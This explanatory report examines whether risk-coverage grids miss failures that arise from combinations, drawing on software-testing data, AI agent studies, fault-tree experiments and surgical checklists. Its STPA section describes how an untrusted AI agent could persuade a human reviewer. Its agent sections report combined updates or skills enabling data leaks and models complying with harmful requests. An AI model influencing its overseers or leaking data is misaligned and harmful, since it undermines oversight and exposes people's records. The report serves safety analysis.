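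In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, mostly in pairs. This time, teams that analysed by interaction found slightly more real threats, averaging 5.9 per team against 5.3. The difference was not significant, but a further test could not show that the methods were equally good. They did not count the threats that teams missed, so the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the original's one significant result about overall performance.

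Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that looking at interactions finds more problems. But the counts included threats of every kind, many of which would be visible from a single element. Teams that worked by interaction might have found fewer threats overall and still found more of the threats that require two elements. The students were also mostly new to security, and the more complicated method may suit experienced analysts better.

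A wider view did help in two industrial case studies. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared analysis by element with a method that follows whole scenarios through a system. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but those who followed scenarios found twice as many high-priority ones. Tuma developed the scenario method, so this result also needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, looking across a system may help analysts spend their time on more serious threats, a benefit that counting threats would not show.

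### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to the most capable AI models. AI companies' safety policies mention workshops, discussions with experts and forecasts as ways to identify risks, but Mylius found that none of the policies describes a systematic method for finding hazards. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether a company's list of risks is complete.

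Mylius analysed a published outline of how a company might argue that it can safely do internal research with an AI agent it does not fully trust. Mylius identified possible causes of failure ranging from a software bug to commercial pressure that delays a shutdown. Some involved several conditions, such as a way for the agent to influence a human reviewer and a reviewer open to persuasion.

This shows that people can apply STPA to an advanced AI system, but not that it works better than the alternatives. Mylius focused on one of 18 hazards, worked through four unsafe actions as illustrations, and used a hypothetical system. The outline he examined was never meant to be complete, so finding omissions in it was not a hard test. He also says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system.

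Mylius does not propose replacing existing risk lists. A company's risk domains can help an analyst define the hazards at the start of STPA, and the scenarios at the end can reveal domains the company left out. A grid could work with STPA in the same way. For the assistant, the privacy row would prompt the analyst to ask how records could leave the company. Using STPA, the analyst would identify record access and outside email as conditions worth testing together, and a covering array could then combine them with the other features. The company could add any dangerous combination to the grid as a new row.

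### Cost, skill and when to stop

All this takes much more work than filling in a grid. Mylius's main evidence that the work is manageable is a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA of a service's reliability. Google reported that they found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be an excellent result for the effort, but it is a judgement in hindsight about one project. Later analyses should also take less work, because a company can reuse much of the diagram when it changes a product.

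Language models could do part of the work, since STPA breaks a large problem into small, well-defined questions. Mylius cites research that recommends treating such uses as experimental until they have been validated, though he expects AI to become more reliable at this kind of work. A model could easily fill a table with plausible unsafe actions, and the full table could give the same false assurance as a full grid.

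The results also depend on who does the analysis. In Mbaka and Tuma's experiment, the best team in each group found ten real threats and the worst found none, a far larger difference than that between the two methods. Tuma and colleagues found that security expertise had only a small effect in the industrial studies, so expertise alone may not explain such gaps. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, but many AI companies may have few such people.

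John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, has been trying to make step 4 more consistent. One of his goals in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas 2023) is to make the analysis depend less on who does it. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas 2025), he wants to help new users who get stuck and to provide a way to check for missing scenarios. These goals suggest that two competent analysts using the standard method could produce different scenarios and have no agreed way to tell whose list was more complete.

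This makes it hard to know when to stop. A team can see when a grid is full, and a covering array is finished once every combination of the chosen size has appeared, even if the list of factors was poor. Step 3 of STPA ends when the analyst has considered every action in the diagram, but there is no limit to the explanations someone could propose in step 4. Security analysis has the same problem. According to Tuma's review of the research, when to end a threat analysis is still an open question, and practitioners settle it case by case.

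A company can limit the work by analyzing only the losses that matter most to it. Mylius points out that analysts can restrict STPA to the unsafe actions that could cause a particular loss, although they still need a detailed diagram of the system. If the company chose leaks of customer data, for example, it would examine those thoroughly but learn nothing new about fraud, and it should state that limit when it reports the result.

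Large companies may also divide the work between teams, which can bring back the original problem. Tuma writes that when several teams each analyse part of a system, they may examine the parts on the boundaries twice or overlook them, and one team's assumptions may contradict another's. Tuma suggests dividing the work by asset instead. One team would then follow customer records from the database through the assistant and into its outgoing email.

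## How often failures come from combinations

A safety team that searches for combinations has less time to check individual risks carefully. If combinations cause few failures, checking the grid cell by cell will find most of the danger, and STPA or a covering array will add little. But if they cause many, even a full grid leaves much of the danger unexamined. Software engineers have been counting how many failures come from combinations for more than 20 years, while counts for AI agents are much newer and harder to interpret.

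### Failures that need only one condition

In the 1990s, NIST began studying how many conditions must hold at once before a program fails. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives two examples from medical device recalls. One device let users set its carbon dioxide alarm above the upper limit without a warning, so a single bad setting was enough to cause the fault. The other, a ventilator, could fail when its altitude setting was zero metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. That failure needs both conditions, so a tester who tried low flow only at other altitudes would miss it.

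The largest of the early studies, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) lists the results alongside those for four other kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

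| Conditions | Medical devices | NASA database | Web server | Web browser | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 68 | 42 | 29 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 93 | 70 | 76 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 98 | 89 | 95 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first two columns support the case for grids. About two-thirds of the failures needed only one condition, so a team that checked every setting separately could have found most of them. Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of 15 commercial operating systems in which tests of individual values triggered more than 80 per cent of the detected errors.

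Some very costly failures were just as simple. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and its software failed to convert a number. A zero in one database field disabled the USS Yorktown, a US Navy ship, by causing a division by zero that crashed the ship's network. Kuhn and colleagues count each as a single-condition failure. But someone who follows Leveson could count Ariane 5 as a combination of old software and a faster rocket, much like the Boeing subsystem that had worked well in a tanker. The number of conditions depends partly on what the person counting takes for granted.

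The other three columns support the critics. Most failures in the web server, the browser and the network software needed at least two conditions. In the network software, 38 per cent needed at least three, so even a test of every pair would have missed them.

Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, also found that testing pairs was not enough. They used 41 faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tests that covered every pair of values found 53 per cent of the faults, and only tests that covered every combination of five values found them all. Researchers had inserted the faults deliberately, so the experiment measures how well the tests work but not what mistakes programmers usually make.

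### Why well-tested software fails differently

The share of failures triggered by a single condition ranges from 17 to 68 per cent. One explanation is that people find simple faults first. If one setting crashes a program, almost anyone who uses it will notice, and the developers will fix it. A fault that needs three unusual settings can survive for years. Slides from SBA Research (2019), an information security centre in Austria, describe testing and use as removing the easy one- and two-condition faults.

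Kuhn made the same suggestion in slides on NASA's website, which compare the failure data with rough numbers of users. The NASA database had tens of users, all testers; the medical devices had hundreds, the server and browser tens of millions, and the network software hundreds of millions. The share of failures caused by a single condition falls steadily along that list, from 68 per cent for the NASA database to 17 per cent for the network software.

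Five systems are too few to settle the question, though, and some of the evidence points the other way. The browser and server data came from early releases that were still in development, which weakens the link with millions of users. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues found no clear difference between products in use and products in development, and failures in the development projects were, if anything, harder to trigger. The idea that complex faults are hard to find has better support. In *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (2016), Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues report that the kind of bug that is difficult to reproduce tends to involve more interacting factors.

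Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and the vaguer reports may well describe the more complicated failures. In the browser and server reports, it was sometimes unclear whether a condition was needed for the failure or just happened to be present. The researchers counted these unclear conditions, so some of the high numbers may be too high.

A thorough check of single conditions leaves only the faults that need a combination. Suppose the NASA database had 100 faults in the proportions above. A perfect check of every condition separately would find 68. The system would be much safer, but repeating the same check would never find the other 32. A test of every pair would find 25 of them. A company that has filled in its grid honestly is in roughly this position. It would probably do better to test combinations next, even if most of the original faults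 involved a single condition.

### Cloud services that each worked correctly

NIST's conditions are mostly settings and inputs of a single program. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied failures between whole systems that different teams build and maintain. They collected public reports of 20 recent cloud incidents from Google, 20 from Microsoft, and all 15 for which Amazon had published a summary. They judged that in 11 of these 55 incidents (20 per cent), each system had behaved correctly by its own specification and the failure came from a mismatch between systems. These 11 incidents lasted between ten minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight disrupted other services.

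One was the Google outage of December 2020. *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (Bergen and Grant, 2020) reported that it knocked out several of the company's main services, and SiliconANGLE (2020) put its length at about an hour. Google's account, which SecurityWeek quotes, lets us follow the failure step by step.

1. In October, Google registered its User ID Service, which identifies people who log in, with a new system for setting quotas. A quota limits the resources that a service can use. Parts of the old quota system stayed in place.
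2. The old parts reported that the User ID Service was using nothing.
3. A grace period delayed any change to the quota, so for weeks the wrong number did no harm.
4. The grace period ended. The automated quota system took the zero as a measure of what the service needed and cut its quota.
5. The User ID Service could no longer do its job, and services that depend on it, including Gmail and YouTube, failed with it.

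Google had safety checks to prevent unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a service with a reported load of zero. A grid with cells for monitoring, quotas and safety checks could have had an accurate entry in every cell. A test in October would also have passed, because the grace period had not ended.

A defender of grids could attribute the same outage to a fault in the old system alone, since Google calls the zero an incorrect report. Tang and colleagues see it as an interaction because the monitor that sent the zero was no longer registered and the quota system misinterpreted the value. They acknowledge that public reports contain little detail and that they had to use their best judgement. Reclassifying a single incident would change the 20 per cent figure by almost two percentage points.

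Some of the other 44 incidents may also have had several causes. Tang and colleagues leave out cases where one system goes down and the systems that depend on it fail to handle the outage, and cases where two systems compete for the same hardware. Perrow would have counted many of these as interactions. A failure inside one system can also require several conditions, as the NIST data show. The 20 per cent therefore measures only one kind of combination, among incidents serious enough for a company to explain in public.

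The team looked closely at 120 failures between seven widely used open-source systems. One involved Spark, which analyses data, and HDFS, which stores files. HDFS gave compressed files a size of −1, but Spark required a size of zero or more, so it stopped when it reached a compressed file. Each rule makes sense alone, and the failure happens only when the two are combined. The developers fixed it by letting Spark accept −1, which doesn't help other programs that read files from HDFS and expect a positive size.

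These 120 cases can't show how common such failures are, because the team found them by searching for reports that named at least two systems. Only 6 per cent of Spark's integration tests, which check how parts work together, ran Spark with another system it depends on. This helps explain why the failures survive testing. Tang and colleagues found 15 discrepancies when they wrote data through Spark or Hive (a system for managing tables) and read it back through the other, or through a different route in Spark. Developers had acknowledged nine by the time the paper came out.

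### Safe updates that make an unsafe agent

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents in the same four situations as the leaking assistant. A harness is everything around an agent's language model, including its memory, instructions, skills and tools. Some agents now update their own harness as they work, for example by saving a lesson in memory or creating a new tool. The researchers tested whether two updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

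In one example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another adds a bank account that the group can use. Bob can use the account only after both updates.

The team used three existing collections of tests. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each one alone, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe without the updates and remained safe and able to do its task with either one alone. An eligible pair counted as a compositional failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates and the record of its actions confirmed that the combination was responsible. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm, and there was no attacker.

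| Test collection | Pairs tried | Eligible pairs | Failures | Share of eligible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

These results are strong evidence that compositional failures happen to real agents without anyone trying to cause them, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen. All 600 AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of one banking request and only 11 updates, so the 22 failures may have a few underlying causes. With 2 failures in 11, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Agent Security Bench has the broadest range of tasks, from law to autonomous driving, and by far the lowest rate.

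Every test also used the same language model, Qwen3-32B, which dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026. A better model might detect that an action is unsafe, or it might identify more quickly how two updates can work together. Zhang and colleagues write that they did not try to estimate how common these failures are in any deployed system.

Another limit is that the eligibility rule removes every pair in which one update was unsafe alone. This is the right way to isolate interactions, but it leaves no single-update failures to compare them with. In AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 pairs were ineligible, some because an update was unsafe and others because an update spoiled the task, and the paper does not give separate numbers. A cell-by-cell check might therefore have caught far more or far fewer problems than the 22 it would have missed.

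Checking every pair of updates would also have missed some failures. The team tested sets of three updates in all eight combinations of present and absent, and kept only the sets that were safe whenever at least one update was missing. With all three updates present, 15 of 138 sets failed in AgentDojo and 3 of 578 failed in Agent Security Bench.

### What it costs to check an agent's combinations

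The number of combinations grows quickly as an agent collects updates. Suppose its memory, instructions and tools each have n versions or entries that could matter. There are 3n² ways to pair entries from two different components and n³ ways to choose one from each of the three. That makes 1,300 combinations with ten entries in each component, and 1,030,000 with 100 in each. Adding an eleventh memory to the ten-entry case creates 120 new combinations to check, because it can combine with any of the ten instructions, any of the ten tools, or one of each.

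Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of dealing with this, using the same 43 failures.

| Method | Failures that still happened | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action before the agent takes it | 1 | 81–140 seconds |
| Retest the whole agent after updates | 12 | 77–138 seconds |
| Retest only changes likely to affect behaviour | 14 | 17–34 seconds |
| Check an action when a listed combination becomes active | 3 | 20–33 seconds |

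The second row shows that even retesting the whole agent missed more than a quarter of the failures. Two updates in the same agent can have no effect on each other until a task uses both, so a test reveals the danger only if it includes such a task.

The last method, the team's own, keeps a list of updates that might interact, and a second language model removes implausible combinations. If every item in a listed combination is in use, a safety check runs before the agent acts. Only 20 to 34 per cent of actions needed a check. The list is close to the one of dangerous combinations that Spera's proof requires, except that a model proposes the entries and some will be wrong. The result is promising, but the team tested the method on the same pairs it had used to demonstrate the problem.

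### Pairs of agent skills

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry from which people can install them. A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that gives an agent a new ability. The team labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the internet, and defined ten forbidden combinations. For example, an agent that can both read files and send data out could leak private documents.

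Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57 per cent) failed the individual check because they each contained a whole forbidden combination. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25 per cent), the two skills together contained a forbidden combination that neither contained alone.

That figure greatly overstates the danger, as Wang and colleagues say. Their program looked for certain words and pieces of code, so it could label a skill as having a capability that the skill's description only mentioned. To correct for this, they sampled 200 hits, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each hit, and a person made the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2 per cent of the hits were real risks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.3 to 27.4. If that share also applies to pairs, about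 4 per cent of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, are risky.

Much of this estimate depends on very few cases. The combination of reading files and sending data out accounts for 43 per cent of all hits, and the auditor judged only 2 of its 20 sampled hits to be real. If the auditor had judged two more to be real, the overall figure would have risen from 18 to about 22 per cent. The estimate also relies on a single human auditor, who could see the models' verdicts before deciding and never overruled the models when they agreed with each other.

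A four per cent rate matters because people install more than two skills. Someone who chose ten of the 651 at random would have 45 pairs, and on average almost two of them would be risky. The individual check is still valuable. A registry that removed every skill that failed it would eliminate more than four-fifths of all possible pairs, but would also lose more than half of its skills, many of them harmless.

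An agent may not carry out a harmful action even when it has the skills to do so. Wang and colleagues gave nine models pairs of skills that made a harmful action possible, along with the same explicit request to perform it. Some models complied in all nine trials, others refused in most or all of them, and one usually completed only the first part of the request.

The team then kept the request the same and changed only the skills, using six models with three runs each.

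| Skills in the agent's instructions | Times the models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill | 11 or 12 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills at all, so the risky pair did not make them more willing. In this test, the model's own disposition mattered more than the pair. A company's choice of model therefore matters a great deal for preventing harmful actions, and an ordinary single-cell check can examine that choice.

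But the control was narrow. The six models had no tools and could only write a reply, so the skills could not change what they were able to do. The request was also openly harmful. The assistant that leaks customer records might refuse such a request and still answer a polite email from someone who pretends to be a customer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, nobody asked for anything harmful, yet agents became unsafe, and only after both updates. A willing model is best seen as one more condition for the harm, alongside a pair of skills that lets the model act. Removing either can prevent the harm.

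### Why the rates do not add up to one answer

It would be convenient to average all these numbers, but they measure different things.

| Evidence | What the researchers counted | How cases got in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, five kinds of software | Failures | Someone reported them in enough detail | 32–83% needed two or more conditions |
| Tang and colleagues | Cloud incidents | Companies published a report | 20% came from mismatches between systems |
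| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of updates | Each update was safe alone | 1.5–18% failed together |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of skills | Each skill passed alone | About 4% had the ingredients for harm |

The first two rows give the share of failures that came from combinations, and the last two give the share of combinations that fail or could fail. One share can be low while the other is high, because a system has far more pairs of parts than individual parts.

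Suppose one cell in ten of the 144-cell grid has a problem of its own, and one pair in a hundred has a problem that needs both cells. That gives about 14 problems in single cells and 103 in pairs. Interactions would cause about seven times as many problems as single cells, even though 99 per cent of pairs are harmless. If only one pair in ten thousand had a problem, there would be about one such problem in the whole grid. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI. People who disagree about whether interactions are rare may be talking about different rates.

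Even results from the same study can be hard to combine. Across Zhang and colleagues' three collections, 43 of 1,411 eligible pairs failed, or 3 per cent, but the average of the three separate rates is 11 per cent. Neither figure is the rate for AI agents in general. The first mostly reflects Agent Security Bench, which has 1,243 of the pairs, while the second gives the 11 pairs from Agent-SafetyBench as much weight as those 1,243.

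NIST's percentages also don't measure severity. They count every failure once, whether it spoiled a display or stopped a ventilator. If 68 simple failures each cost €1,000 and 32 combined ones each cost €5,000, the combined failures would cause 70 per cent of the damage. A simple failure can also be very costly, as Ariane 5 shows. Tang and colleagues' sample consists of serious incidents, so it shows only that combinations can be serious. To learn whether they are worse than other failures, we would need to compare both kinds in a sample that also includes minor incidents.

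In all five kinds of software that NIST examined, some failures needed only one condition, and in two of them most did, so checking risks one at a time is worth doing. But between about a third and four-fifths of failures, depending on the kind of software, needed a combination of conditions, which is too many to treat as exceptions. In AI agents, parts that look harmless can fail together in ordinary use, but we don't know what share of all failures this causes.

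### What a broad cell can hide

NIST's figures can't be applied directly to a coverage grid, because a condition is much smaller than a cell. A condition might be a file name that is too long or an altitude setting of zero, while a cell such as "misuse at deployment" covers every way anyone could abuse a system once it is in use. A tester could find 68 per cent of the failures in the NASA database by trying every condition that matters, but nobody does that for misuse at deployment. A team might fill the cell after trying 50 fraudulent requests, even though a 51st would have worked. A full grid can therefore miss simple failures as well as combined ones.

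A combination can also fall within one broad cell. If a grid has a single cell for misuse at deployment, that cell could cover both the customer-service assistant's access to records and its use of email. A reviewer who tested each feature separately and wrote "no leak" would still miss a leak that requires both.

The share of risks that fall between cells depends partly on how finely the grid is divided. Suppose a system has 1,440 conditions that could matter, spread evenly over 144 cells. Of the roughly one million possible pairs of conditions, more than 99 per cent join different cells. Merging the cells into nine equal ones lowers that share to 89 per cent, and merging them into one lowers it to zero, but the system remains equally dangerous. Anyone who defends a grid by saying that few risks cross its cells should first show that the cells are small enough for the claim to be meaningful.

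Smaller cells take more work, because there are more of them to fill and far more pairs to consider. An easier improvement is to record in each cell which conditions the test varied and which it held fixed. The assistant's two test entries each noted which feature was off, so a reader who compared them could see which test was missing. The reader couldn't have seen this if both entries had just said "tested, no leak".

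## Whether completed assessments make people overconfident

A note about what a test left out is useful only if somebody reads it and draws the right conclusion. Missing rows or untested combinations in a grid will do little harm to people who expect gaps and lower their confidence to allow for them, but people who forget what the grid omits may become overconfident. In the 1970s, psychologists began to test which of these happens, using the example of a car that won't start.

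### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. Engineers use them to work out how a reactor or aircraft could fail. A tree can lack a branch, just as a coverage grid can lack a row. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and main results. One group of college students saw a tree with six kinds of cause and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree that lacked three of the six causes. Everyone was warned that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility, and estimated how many of every 100 delays came from each branch. These were the average answers.

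| Cause of the delay | Full tree (93 people) | Tree A (29 people) | Tree B (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

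Students with the full tree attributed a combined 46.8 of every 100 delays to the starting system, the ignition, mischief and "all other problems". Tree A omitted the first three causes, so students with that tree should have attributed about 46.8 delays to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0. About six of the 39 delays that should have moved to that branch did, and the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. With tree B, 15 of the 53 delays that should have moved did.

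The "correct" figures come from other students' answers, not garage records, so the experiment shows that people's estimates depended on what they were shown, but not which group was right about cars.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This is more worrying than misjudging which risk is largest, because someone who makes that mistake may still be worried enough about the total. People who lower their estimate of the total because branches are missing have gained confidence from an omission, which is false assurance in the sense used here.

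The team then tested garage mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 6.0 delays to other problems. The 16 who saw tree A, which omitted the ignition, starting system and mischief branches, attributed 21.5 to other problems, though the first group's answers implied 44.1. Their 21.5 was less than the 24.8 that the first group attributed to the ignition alone.

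Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the delays they should have moved, compared with 16 per cent for students with the same tree. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics made less than half the correction needed.

The 1978 paper also found that a cause seemed more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. The maker of a grid must likewise decide whether to give each risk one row or several. A grid with four rows for cyberattacks and one for job losses might lead readers to think cyberattacks are the larger danger, even if every entry is fair.

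### Why the missing causes disappear

Later researchers confirmed the effect but disagreed about its cause. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Dubé-Rioux and Russo found it among hospitality managers who worked with a tree of reasons why a restaurant might fail. They favoured availability, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. On this account, a driver who sees no ignition branch doesn't think of ignition faults and so doesn't allow for them.

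Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared availability with two other explanations. One is ambiguity. The branches have vague names, so a student with tree A might count a dead starter motor as a battery problem. The other is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. To distinguish the three explanations, they varied how believable the cover story was and, in a separate task, recorded which causes people could think of.

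The explanations differ on whether people are making a mistake. Availability implies that readers have forgotten something, whereas under ambiguity they may have remembered the starter motor but counted it under another branch, and their overall view of the danger could be sound. But ambiguity doesn't easily explain why people with shortened trees thought a failure less likely overall, because moving a cause between branches shouldn't change the total.

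Readers of a completed grid can often reasonably trust that a competent safety team has listed the main risks, much as a patient trusts a doctor to mention the main side effects. That trust becomes a problem when the list comes from somewhere else, such as a general taxonomy that the team copied without asking what was different about its own product. Readers usually can't tell whether this has happened.

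People may also start by giving each branch an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14 per cent with seven branches and 25 per cent with four, regardless of what the missing branches contained. Starting from an equal share would make the "other" figure rise somewhat in a shortened tree, but not nearly enough, which is roughly what happened.

### How far a fault tree resembles a grid

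A coverage grid rarely has a row for "all other problems" or a warning that the list is incomplete. The students had both and still went wrong, so readers of a grid might do worse. But the students had to make their answers add up to 100, which forced them to put the missing delays somewhere. Readers of a grid don't have to divide up 100 units of risk, so we can't assume their error would be the same size.

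The experiments also removed whole causes, so they did not test whether people overlook a failure that needs two of the listed causes at once, such as a weak battery that matters only on a very cold morning. People who forget a cause that is missing from the list may well also forget a combination of two causes that are on it, though this is a guess.

Also, no branch was marked as a problem that somebody had dealt with. A list of unsolved dangers can frighten people more than it reassures them. Slovic and colleagues point out that just discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem riskier. Their example is research on recombinant DNA, where scientists raised some remote and hypothetical risks and soon regretted it. Adding rows to a grid could have the same effect. But the question that matters for coverage grids is how people interpret a long list of dangers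 with a tick beside each one.

The same paper also gives evidence that people who make assessments are overconfident. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73 per cent of the time, although those odds imply 99 per cent. People who had heard a 20-minute lecture on probability did better, but they were still right only 83 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more. In another study, seven internationally known engineers each predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

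This shows that people who produce estimates tend to be too sure of them, but not that producing the estimates made them overconfident. Testing that would require comparing the engineers with equally qualified colleagues who had done no analysis, and who might have been just as confident or more so.

Misplaced confidence can lead people to take greater risks. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer and so encourage people to build on the flood plain. When a flood does come, it destroys so much more that the average yearly loss is higher than before the dams. A completed grid could have a similar effect if a company took it as permission to give an AI system more access than it otherwise would have.

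### A surgical checklist with a large effect

The fault-tree experiments are about what people leave out of their thinking. Surgical checklists provide evidence on how well items marked "done" indicate safety. Unlike a coverage grid, a checklist is meant to prompt people to act, but both produce a record of completed items, and for checklists we know what happened to the patients.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges afterwards. The study covered eight hospitals, in places including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania.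 The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards.

Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. Outcomes improved markedly even though more than four in ten patients still missed at least one of these steps while the checklist was in use.

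The figures for individual hospitals are odder than the averages.

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
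| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Hospital 5 had by far the largest fall in complications, yet none of its patients received all six steps, before or after the checklist was introduced. Before the checklist, its teams never confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud, and never completed a sponge count. Afterwards they usually did both, but no patient had a documented airway check, so every patient still failed the combined measure. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, an improvement that probably saved many patients from serious illness but did not show in the combined measure.

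At Hospital 1, by contrast, teams were already completing nearly everything and their score didn't move, yet complications still fell by 40 per cent. Something other than the six steps may have improved, such as how well team members talked to each other. The checklist required them to introduce themselves and discuss the operation, which earlier research had linked to better results, but Haynes and colleagues had no way to measure how faithfully the teams did this. People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied, and some of the change at any one hospital will be chance.

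### A similar checklist with no clear effect

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, which in effect created a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted its checklist. Most hospitals used a Canadian version, and a few used the WHO's.

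| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Compliance | All six tracked steps for 56.7% of patients | Checklist used in 92% of operations at first, then at least 98% |

The Ontario figures are adjusted for differences in patients' age, health and type of operation. Neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but not a small one. Its results are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more.

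Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance but saw almost no benefit, while the eight hospitals in the earlier study saw a large benefit even though their teams often skipped steps. One explanation is that the two compliance figures measure different things. The figure for the eight hospitals measured whether patients received particular kinds of care. In Ontario, a coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the hospital reported the total. A nurse could truthfully count a checklist as completed whether everyone discussed it or somebody mumbled through it while the surgeon was washing.

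The figures may also have been too high. The Hospitalist covered an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard, which accompanied the Ontario results, under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations.

At that hospital, the odds of death fell by about three-quarters for patients whose teams completed the whole list and rose by more than half for those whose teams completed none of it. Urbach and colleagues think that much of this difference comes from which patients fall into each group. A team rushing to save someone after a car crash has less time for paperwork, and that patient is more likely to die whatever the team does. A completed checklist can therefore be a sign of a calm operation without causing a good result. Similarly, companies with full risk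 grids may have fewer accidents because well-run companies tend to both avoid accidents and complete their paperwork.

Training may matter too. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists that covered the patient's whole hospital stay. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals offered some education or a special programme, but the province did not require formal team training before public reporting began.

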